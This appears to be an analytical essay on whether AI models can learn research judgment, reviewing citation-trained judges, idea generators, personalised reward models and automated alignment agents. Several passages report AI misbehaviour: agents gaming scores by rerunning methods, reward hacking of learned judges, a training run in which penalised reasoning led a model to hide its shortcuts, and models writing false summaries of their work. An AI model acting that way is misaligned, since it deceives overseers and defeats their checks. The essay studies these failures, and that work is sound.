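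Scientific Judge is a language model trained to predict which of two papers has more citations. It reads both titles and abstracts and reasons about them before answering. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is verifiable because anyone can look up the citation counts, but those counts measure popularity rather than merit.

The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter version. Each pair of papers is shown in both orders, and an answer counts only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

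| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so the training brought a modest open model up to about the level of a much stronger one. Part of the skill also carries over between fields, since a version trained only on computer science still improved in mathematics and physics.

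The judge may simply have learned to recognise famous laboratories or popular topics. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same professor, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. The trained models still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 points. The peer-review result is also evidence that the judge learned more than who became famous, because reviewers score a paper before it has had time to collect most of its citations.

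However, the judge reads abstracts of finished papers, which usually report how well the method worked. Nobody knows that when choosing a project. Predicting that a method with excellent results will be cited is much easier than predicting the results themselves.

*TastyBench* came closer to the second task. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each gained citations. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the team turned these choices into an Elo ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the order poorly, even when the prompt specified citation velocity as the only criterion. Summaries of 300 to 400 words didn't help much. When Gemini received each paper's full introduction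 and methods, which often hint at the results, the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking reached 0.525.

These scores look much worse than Tong and colleagues' because the task was harder. All 38 papers covered one narrow topic, every one had at least 20 citations, and the results were missing. The models also date from 2025. Nobody has tested people on this task, so we can't tell from the low scores whether models are worse than researchers.

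Mahajan and colleagues suspect that their measure, citation velocity, partly reflects how much computing power a team had or how prestigious its authors were. They also point out that published papers mostly report experiments that worked, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. Spotting such ideas early may be the most valuable part of research judgment. The same objection applies to Scientific Judge.

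### From a judge to an idea generator

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. During training, it writes a group of ideas for each paper, and each idea's reward is its win rate against the others as judged by Scientific Judge, the same method Pref-GRPO uses for images. The training set was 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

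To test the trained model, the team had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compare each of its ideas with one from the same model before training and vote on which had more potential. The table gives the trained model's win rates on 200 papers from the training months and 200 from August to December.

| Idea generator | Judge used in training | January–July papers | August–December papers |
|---|---|---|---|
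| 30 billion weights | Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion weights | The same judge before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion weights | Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

So the ideas did improve by a measure other than their own judge, but that measure relied on three more language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person rated the ideas or carried one out.

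In the middle row, an ordinary small language model that had never trained on citations still raised the win rate from 50% to more than 70%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from learning to write ideas that a language model rates highly, and training on citations accounted for at most the rest. The remaining gap of about 10 points is probably real, since it appears in both periods, but the three voters may favor the same kinds of ideas as the judge.

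One published example shows how this could go wrong. Scientific Thinker proposed rewarding a model for straying from its usual reasoning when the new path has "high potential". While working out the idea, it suggested "maybe a confidence threshold?" as a way to measure that potential. Deciding what counts as potential is most of the problem, but a reader of the finished title and abstract might not notice how little thought it had received.

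The larger trained model won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini. This is a big jump for an open model of its size, but the three competitors also voted on the winners.

### Learning from hindsight

If verdicts on ideas are unreliable, one remedy is to use what happened afterwards. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for research in quantum computing and related fields, and also try to learn a particular researcher's preferences.

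Their system first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every user. Taste then consists of the weights that a person gives them. For two proposals A and B,

U = Σ wₖ · (aₖ − bₖ) + adjustments from written rules

where aₖ and bₖ are the scores on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. If U is positive, the system predicts that the person prefers A. Suppose A is one point more novel and B one point more general. Someone with weights of 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for generality gets U = 0.4 and prefers A, while someone with the opposite weights gets −0.4 and prefers B.

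The system uses hindsight only during training. A student model judges a proposal from what was known at the time. A teacher model also receives later information, such as results, follow-up papers and citations, and uses it to work out why the student went wrong. If the student gave a high novelty score based only on the proposal's claim to be novel, the teacher revises the instructions to require evidence. A screening step rejects any revision that reveals the outcome, and the system keeps a revision only if it passes a test on other proposals. Training changes only the written scoring instructions, rules and notes, not the network's weights.

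Seven quantum researchers each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 for testing. The score gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about, and again requires the right answer in both orders. The full system scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best competing method and 0.479 for GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt.

This is weak evidence of learning individual taste, because the system scored 0.680 before it had received any comparisons from the person in question. Those comparisons added 0.013, less than the weight of one average pair among the 70 in the test. Hindsight didn't contribute much here either, since the score was still 0.670 without the distillation procedure. Fan and colleagues show two researchers making opposite choices on the same pairs, so tastes evidently differ, but fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn them.

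The team also tried the system with 20 researchers from quantum research, computer science, statistics and medicine, who browsed a changing list of proposals. When the system's ranking differed from that of a model that simply read the person's history, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68.4% of the cases that weren't ties. Engagement ranged from inspecting a proposal to adopting it. This measure of interest is useful for a recommendation tool, but it doesn't show whether the research would work.

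### Guarding against polished but empty ideas

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more ratings from each person. Two PhD researchers each rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, 2,000 ideas that five language models wrote in response to 400 real requests. Three language models rated the same ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and used it to train a small idea generator, Qwen3-8B, for that rater.

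The reward model trained on the first PhD researcher's ratings ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly. On the same pairs, the one trained on the second researcher's ratings scored 74.7%, and those trained on language models' ratings scored between 54% and 67%. The two researchers apparently had more in common with each other than with the language models, although the reward models for people and for language models also received different inputs. For at least these two researchers, the reward model learned mostly taste they shared rather than taste particular to one of them.

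Gu and colleagues expected reward hacking. A generator could raise its score by repackaging known work, writing persuasively or stating hoped-for results as if they were established. They therefore added several guards:

- Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty.
- A separate quality judge scores the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each score s becomes a penalty of (4 − s)/4.
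- Ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose points, up to a maximum of 2 at 4,000 characters. A wrong format also costs 2.

Suppose an idea gets a taste score of 4.5 and quality scores of 4, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The penalties for the quality scores are 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which total 1. If the idea is 3,000 characters long, it loses another 1, so its reward is 4.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5. A shorter idea with a taste score of 4 and no quality penalties would earn 4.

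The team removed one part at a time from the version trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language-model raters, and had Terra compare each reduced version with the full one on 76 requests. Terra preferred the full version to the one without the quality judge 69 times, to the one without the taste reward 51 times, and to the one without neutral rewriting 45 times. The quality judge clearly mattered most. Without it, the learned taste score was evidently easy to exploit, as with pictures. The evidence for rewriting is weak, since 45 of 76 could be luck. But Terra compared the ideas in their original wording, so if polished wording affects Terra's choices, this test would understate the benefit of rewriting.

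The two PhD researchers then compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One researcher preferred the personal generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The result is promising for a generator with only eight billion weights, but it doesn't establish much.

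Gu and colleagues didn't test whether each person preferred their own generator to the other person's. They ran this test only on the language models, which preferred their own generators in every combination, by margins from 19–11 to 29–1. As with Scientific Thinker, nobody has carried out the proposed research.

### When a benchmark can choose between ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, avoided most of these difficulties by working on problems where each idea could be tried and measured. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model, tried them and read each other's results. Each trial took about half an hour of training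 on one GPU.

Every method received a score from three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of the shares of each gap closed. For example, a method that raises one benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.55 closes 50% of the first gap and 10% of the second. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 22%, while an ordinary average would be 30%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting a single test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

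The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never had access to, for all ten faults, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This matters because agents that try hundreds of methods could easily find one that works only on the tests they are optimising for.

For comparison, 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety research and a paper on one of the faults, spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach their first winning method.

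The contest gave the agents an advantage. The people couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it a little. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. A fair comparison would give the people the same benchmarks and number of attempts, but few employers would pay for that when a researcher costs $150 an hour and an agent about $4.

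The agents' success may come less from judgment than from being able to test many ideas quickly. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one familiar family, and across the ten faults the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no detectable difference when 30 runs with one were compared with 30 without. Someone who can try 150 ideas in two days doesn't need to know in advance which is best. Choosing well at the start would matter far more if each trial took four months, as with the proposals in TASTE.

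Even here, Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Code checks and hidden tests prevented any cheat from becoming the reported method for a fault, but those checks work only where attempts are scored. People had also made the earlier decisions, including which ten faults to work on and which benchmarks to trust.

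## Does the success of image models carry over to research judgment?

The progress of image and video models suggests an argument about research, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Image and video models improved greatly without a ground-truth checker.
2. Feedback from judges caused a substantial part of this improvement.
3. People or models can judge research accurately, often and soon enough to train on.
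4. Training against those judgments produces real gains before it exploits their errors.

Therefore AI can acquire research judgment in the same way.

If premises 3 and 4 are both true of research, the conclusion more or less follows, even without the example of image models. Image models matter because they disprove the simple view that AI can't improve at anything a program can't grade.

The analogy is also imperfect because research judgment is the ability to evaluate research, and an image generator doesn't evaluate images. The closest equivalent in images is a reward model such as PickScore, which learned from people's choices to predict a stranger's preference about as well as another person can. A research version would first have to learn from experts which proposals are good, and could then be used to train another model to write better ones.

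### No checker, but quick verdicts

Premise 1 is true, though the evidence for it may seem circular, since developers use people's choices both to train image models and to measure their progress. The leading model of September 2026 has an expected win rate of 92% over DALL-E 3, which is far too large to be a quirk of the voters. Some of the progress in spelling and counting came from rewards that are close to a checker, but light, texture and composition also improved, and no checker helped with those.

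The success of image models may not carry over well to research. Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. A chemical reaction either produces a given substance or doesn't, but finding out takes laboratory work. Many different poems could fit a list of constraints, yet a reader can quickly check whether a particular poem does.

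Image models show that AI can improve at tasks that have no definite answers, such as making a picture or writing a poem. A proposed experiment is often more like a chemical reaction, in that the method will either work or fail, and nobody can tell which by looking at the proposal. The usual problem in research is that the answers take so long to arrive.

### How much the judges contributed

Premise 2 is weaker. Based on the rough estimate from arena ratings, preference training accounts for only 5% to 19% of the gap between DALL-E 3 and the top-rated model, and most of the rest came from improvements made to the models before preference training.

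The argument that the success of image models carries over to research judgment is weakened by a difference in training data. Image generators were pre-trained on hundreds of millions of examples of what they were supposed to make. Research judgment consists largely of choices, which published papers rarely record. Papers usually leave out the ideas that somebody talked a colleague out of and the odd result that a team nearly ignored. The research described in a language model's training data is mostly projects that somebody chose, finished and published.

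A small share of the total may still be a valuable gain. After training on preferences and checklists, FLUX.2-dev won about 60% of votes against the version without that training. The estimate also leaves out the effect of human taste on pre-training through the choice of pictures. If a language model has already picked up some research judgment from the text it was trained on, a modest amount of feedback might be enough to bring it out.

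For images, "useful" would be a safer word than "substantial". For research, it's unclear whether models have much hidden judgment to bring out. Most models scored near chance on TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, which isn't encouraging, but nobody had trained them for the task.

### Time, numbers and agreement

Premise 3 is where pictures and research differ most.

| | Pictures | Research proposals |
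|---|---|---|
| Time per verdict | A few seconds | About ten minutes per proposal in TASTE |
| Number of verdicts | About 5.6 million votes for Arena's reward model | 92 test pairs in TASTE, 4,000 human ratings in TIGER |
| Agreement between two experts | About 58% for graphic designers | 53% for safety researchers working alone, 68% when confident after discussion |
| Delay before the truth is known | None, if the aim is to please the viewer | Months for the result, often years for its importance |

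The time per verdict and the number of verdicts needed are probably the smaller problem. In the Arena experiment, the first 100,000 votes brought most of the gain, so a research judge might not need millions of verdicts either. At twenty minutes per pair, 100,000 choices between proposals would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 people working full time for a year, and would cost $5 million at $150 an hour. A leading AI company could afford that, but it might have more trouble finding 17 experienced researchers willing to do nothing but read proposals.

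Disagreement raises the price. Let a be the probability that two experts agree. If every pair has a right answer, and each expert finds it independently with the same probability, then the number of votes needed for a reliable majority is proportional to

(2 − 2a) / (2a − 1)

The formula gives 2.3 for the picture annotators in the ImageReward data, whose agreement a was about 0.65. It gives 15.7 for the safety researchers working alone, whose a was 0.53, so they would need about seven times as many votes per pair. If a is 0.5, no number of votes is enough, and the researchers' agreement across all judgments after discussion was 49%.

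On confident verdicts, the researchers agreed slightly more often than the picture annotators did, so a developer could keep only those. But such verdicts are rare, and a judge trained on them would learn mainly from easy cases, not the hard ones where someone choosing between two decent proposals needs help.

Ten researchers can all like a proposal and all be mistaken about whether it will work, because their judgment is a forecast. A person who likes a picture can't be mistaken about liking it, so human choices between pictures are very close to what the developer wants.

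Toner notes that people often judge work they couldn't have done themselves, as when someone who can't draw recognises a good logo. This is a fair reply to the claim that a judge must be as skilled as the model it trains. It applies less well to research proposals, because much of what makes a proposal good isn't in the text.

### Waiting for the results

Some researchers think this approach can't work for research judgment because feedback takes too long. They argue that even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only over time, from the idea's effect on the world. If so, model judges, human preferences and simulated research would be poor substitutes for that evidence, however cleverly developers combined them.

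For old research, however, the outcomes are already known. A developer can give a model only what researchers knew in 2015, ask it to choose between two projects, and compare its answer with what happened. Judges trained on citations already do something similar, but the records cover only projects that somebody carried out. A model trained on the later papers may also have memorized the outcomes, which would make it look better at prediction than it is.

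Another reply is to start with research that gives quick results. When Claude agents looked for ways to reduce sycophancy and other faults in small models, each trial took about half an hour, so a four-month project could fit roughly 5,800 trials run one after another. One researcher behind the AI safety benchmark TASTE separates taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research for this reason. They expect developers to build benchmarks for the easy-to-verify kind, train models to do well on them, and get much better models by default.

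Small decisions inside a long project may also be easier to judge than the project itself. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* cites an Anthropic test based on real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. The post concludes that AI is on its way to automating taste. If the figures are right, they are impressive and suggest that models have at least some research judgment. But the test covered only single steps in projects that people had already chosen, and a step that looks better doesn't always lead to a better result.

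*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* suggests having people and AI do research together, each contributing what they are good at, to shorten the researcher's feedback loop. This seems sensible, although it won't shorten steps such as clinical trials. It could also produce training data, because the records would show which suggestions people accepted and what came of them.

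Premise 3 is therefore plausible for research in which a trial takes minutes or hours. But when a trial takes months, most of the available judgments are forecasts by people who often disagree. Success with quick trials may not carry over to slow ones, which require more foresight.

### What a pass–fail verdict can hide

Models could be getting better at producing research ideas even if none of the ideas are good enough to use yet. A researcher who tries each new model may then wrongly conclude that nothing is improving. An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong shows how this could happen.

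A researcher asked 12 language models, released over about three years, to reproduce a known experiment in AI safety. In the experiment, a small network identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing those pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Both choose their moves with a search algorithm. The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts.

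Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall. GPT-3 quickly lost track of the task, GPT-4 built neither the search nor the debate correctly, and o1 produced genuine versions of both in one attempt out of three. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although a pass–fail chart makes the ability seem to appear all at once.

Some arithmetic shows why. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴:

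| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 97% | 65% |

Going from 70% to 80% is a real improvement, but somebody who only asks whether the program works would hardly notice.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training, because models' attempts were so poor that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade. Once models wrote partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. A task can therefore look unverifiable partly because the models attempting it are weak.

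This result is a good reason not to infer too much from a run of failures. It is weaker evidence about research judgment, because the task was to reproduce a paper whose correct answer was known, and much of the work was programming. Nobody could write a list like the task's 14 requirements in advance for a good new research question. The result also comes from only one task, with three attempts per model.

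The warning also can't explain the scores on TASTE, because TASTE counts correct choices instead of giving a single pass or fail. But the test is so small that an improvement from 50% to 55% would be hard to detect.

### A sixth finger and a flawed experiment

Premise 4 requires that training improve the research before it exploits the judge's weak spots. Training met this requirement for pictures partly because faults such as a sixth finger are easy to see, so developers can train a judge to detect them.

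A flawed experiment can look just like a sound one. In the LessWrong test, some models wrote programs that seemed mostly correct but left out a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the two players cooperated when they should have competed. A reader of the finished report would have no reason to suspect the error.

Suppose a judge gives a sound but modest study 6 points out of 10. A flawed study with more exciting results gets 10, unless the judge finds the flaw and gives it 0. If the judge finds the flaw with probability d, the flawed study's average reward is

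10 · (1 − d)

With d = 0.9, as might be the case for an extra finger, the average is 1 and training discourages the fault. With d = 0.3, the average is 7 and training favours the flawed study over the sound one. The same happens for any d below 0.4, because the judge misses the flaw often enough, even if it penalises the flaw whenever it notices it.

Developers can also use a visible fault to decide when to stop training. Viewers notice when video clips have almost stopped moving, so a developer can go back to an earlier version of the generator. Faults in research ideas might show only after somebody has spent months carrying them out. The gains may well come before the exploitation, as the premise says, but the developer wouldn't know which version to keep.

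Rewards can even make faults harder to find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

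If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, which the report doesn't establish, silent shortcuts became about four times as common. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 would have been silent. By the end there would have been 126 shortcuts, and 36.4% of them, about 46, would have been silent. In a comparable run where the judge could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

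The same thing could easily happen with research reports. Suppose a judge takes off points whenever a report admits that its comparison was unfair. The generator can raise its score by running a fair comparison or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out takes much less work.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it is misrepresenting its work. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that in such cases the reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff.

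Model judges may reward such writing. In a test at Meta, they preferred AI-written sections of academic papers in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). After making the judges favour the experts' writing, one of the researchers claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem", but the human evidence was 38 judgments, and in 18 of these the researchers were rating sections of their own papers. Better judges of prose would help, but a well-written section can still report a flawed experiment.

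Developers have reasonable ways to address these problems. They can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. They can also rerun its code, keep some tests hidden, as in the work on sycophancy, and have another team repeat a sample of its experiments, all of which raise d. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging if the measurements would also have caught silent cheating.

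These replies work best where the experiment takes few resources to run. For proposals that nobody has carried out, the case for premise 4 rests on idea generators whose gains were measured mostly by other language models. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that even for pictures, reward models "often fail to generalize". A judge of proposals trained on a few thousand ratings will probably have more weak spots than one trained on millions of votes.

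### Who chooses the project

Even if all four premises were true, training on research in the same way as on images might leave out the most important skill, which is choosing what is worth researching. An image generator draws what its prompt describes and never has to decide what is worth drawing.

An essay by a mathematician and Anthropic Fellow, written jointly with Claude Opus 4.7, argues more generally that the lack of a checker is not the main obstacle to developing taste. People acquire literary taste and scientific judgment from noisy, incomplete feedback, so such feedback must be enough for some learners. The outside reward only has to anchor the learner's own sense of how a piece of work is going.

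According to the essay, what a model learns depends on how much it controls, because training strengthens whatever the model itself did to produce a rewarded result. A child who picks a science project, designs it and runs it gets feedback on the choice of question, while a child who receives a finished plan learns only to carry it out. Pre-training gives a model no choices, since the model predicts text that other people selected. On this view, later training can sharpen the resulting model but will not easily give it a new point of view.

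It supports this with an experiment by Held and Hein. Two kittens grew up with the same visual experience, but one walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small carriage. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate its movements normally.

The essay strengthens the argument from image models by implying that premise 3 requires more accuracy than learning needs. But it also gives a reason to doubt the conclusion, since a model trained to carry out other people's prompts could become excellent at that and still be unable to choose what to work on.

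The evidence is thin, however. Kittens learning to walk are very different from a language model choosing a research topic, and the claim about the limits of later training is mostly speculation. A developer could test the main idea by training two copies of a model on the same number of short research projects, letting one choose its projects and assigning the other's at random. If the essay is right, the first copy should then be better at picking promising projects in a new field.

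### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

AI might also acquire research judgment without anyone or anything grading its research. Checkers can grade millions of attempts at mathematics and programming, and the skills a model learns there might carry over to other work.

In 2025, Toner asked where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can grade answers to hard problems automatically, and how much gains in those areas carry over to others. Some habits seem general, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts. Toner's best guess was that automatic grading would extend to some new areas but cover only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. Toner also guessed that gains would carry over well enough for developers to get excellent results elsewhere from small, hand-picked datasets. These could still need hundreds or thousands of examples per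 area, which is a realistic number for expert verdicts on research.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more confident. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to those. If that path failed, he expected AI to do all the verifiable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

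Patel objected that people get better at tasks both with and without checks, so the emphasis on verification suggests that the models don't really generalise. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw models generalise substantially from tasks with checks to tasks without them, and he compared this with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. As developers add more kinds of task, he expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course.

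The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. The web contains text about almost everything, so broadening pre-training mostly meant collecting more of it. Broadening reinforcement learning requires a way to score each new kind of task, which slow research lacks. Amodei also runs a company that sells these models, and he gives no figures for the spread in the interview.

Observers disagree about how well models do on tasks they weren't trained on. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei, and adds that models often work well on such tasks, though less well than on the ones they trained on. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, describes the spread to tasks without a checker as "unclear even after two years of trying". It argues that models improved mainly at what developers had explicitly trained them to do.

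A number would help to settle this. One candidate is

spread = share of the gap closed on unchecked tasks / share of the gap closed on checked tasks

If training on mathematics removes 60% of a model's mathematical errors and brings it 15% of the way to expert level at choosing proposals, the spread is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Nobody seems to have published this figure for research judgment. Calculating it would require trustworthy verdicts on the proposals, so testing would need judges even though training does not.

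Models that lead on other tests score near chance on TASTE, which suggests that little of the success of image models has carried over to research judgment so far. A similar gap exists even in programming. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that many code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests would not be good enough to merge into the real project.

The checkable part of research may be large. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that more tasks are verifiable than people think, once all their necessary parts are included. In a typical machine-learning project, somebody can check whether the code does what the paper describes, whether test data leaked into training, and whether the older method got as much tuning as the new one. A model trained on thousands of such checks could become very good at spotting flawed experiments, which would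 also strengthen premise 4. Deciding which experiment to spend the next four months on would still require another kind of feedback.
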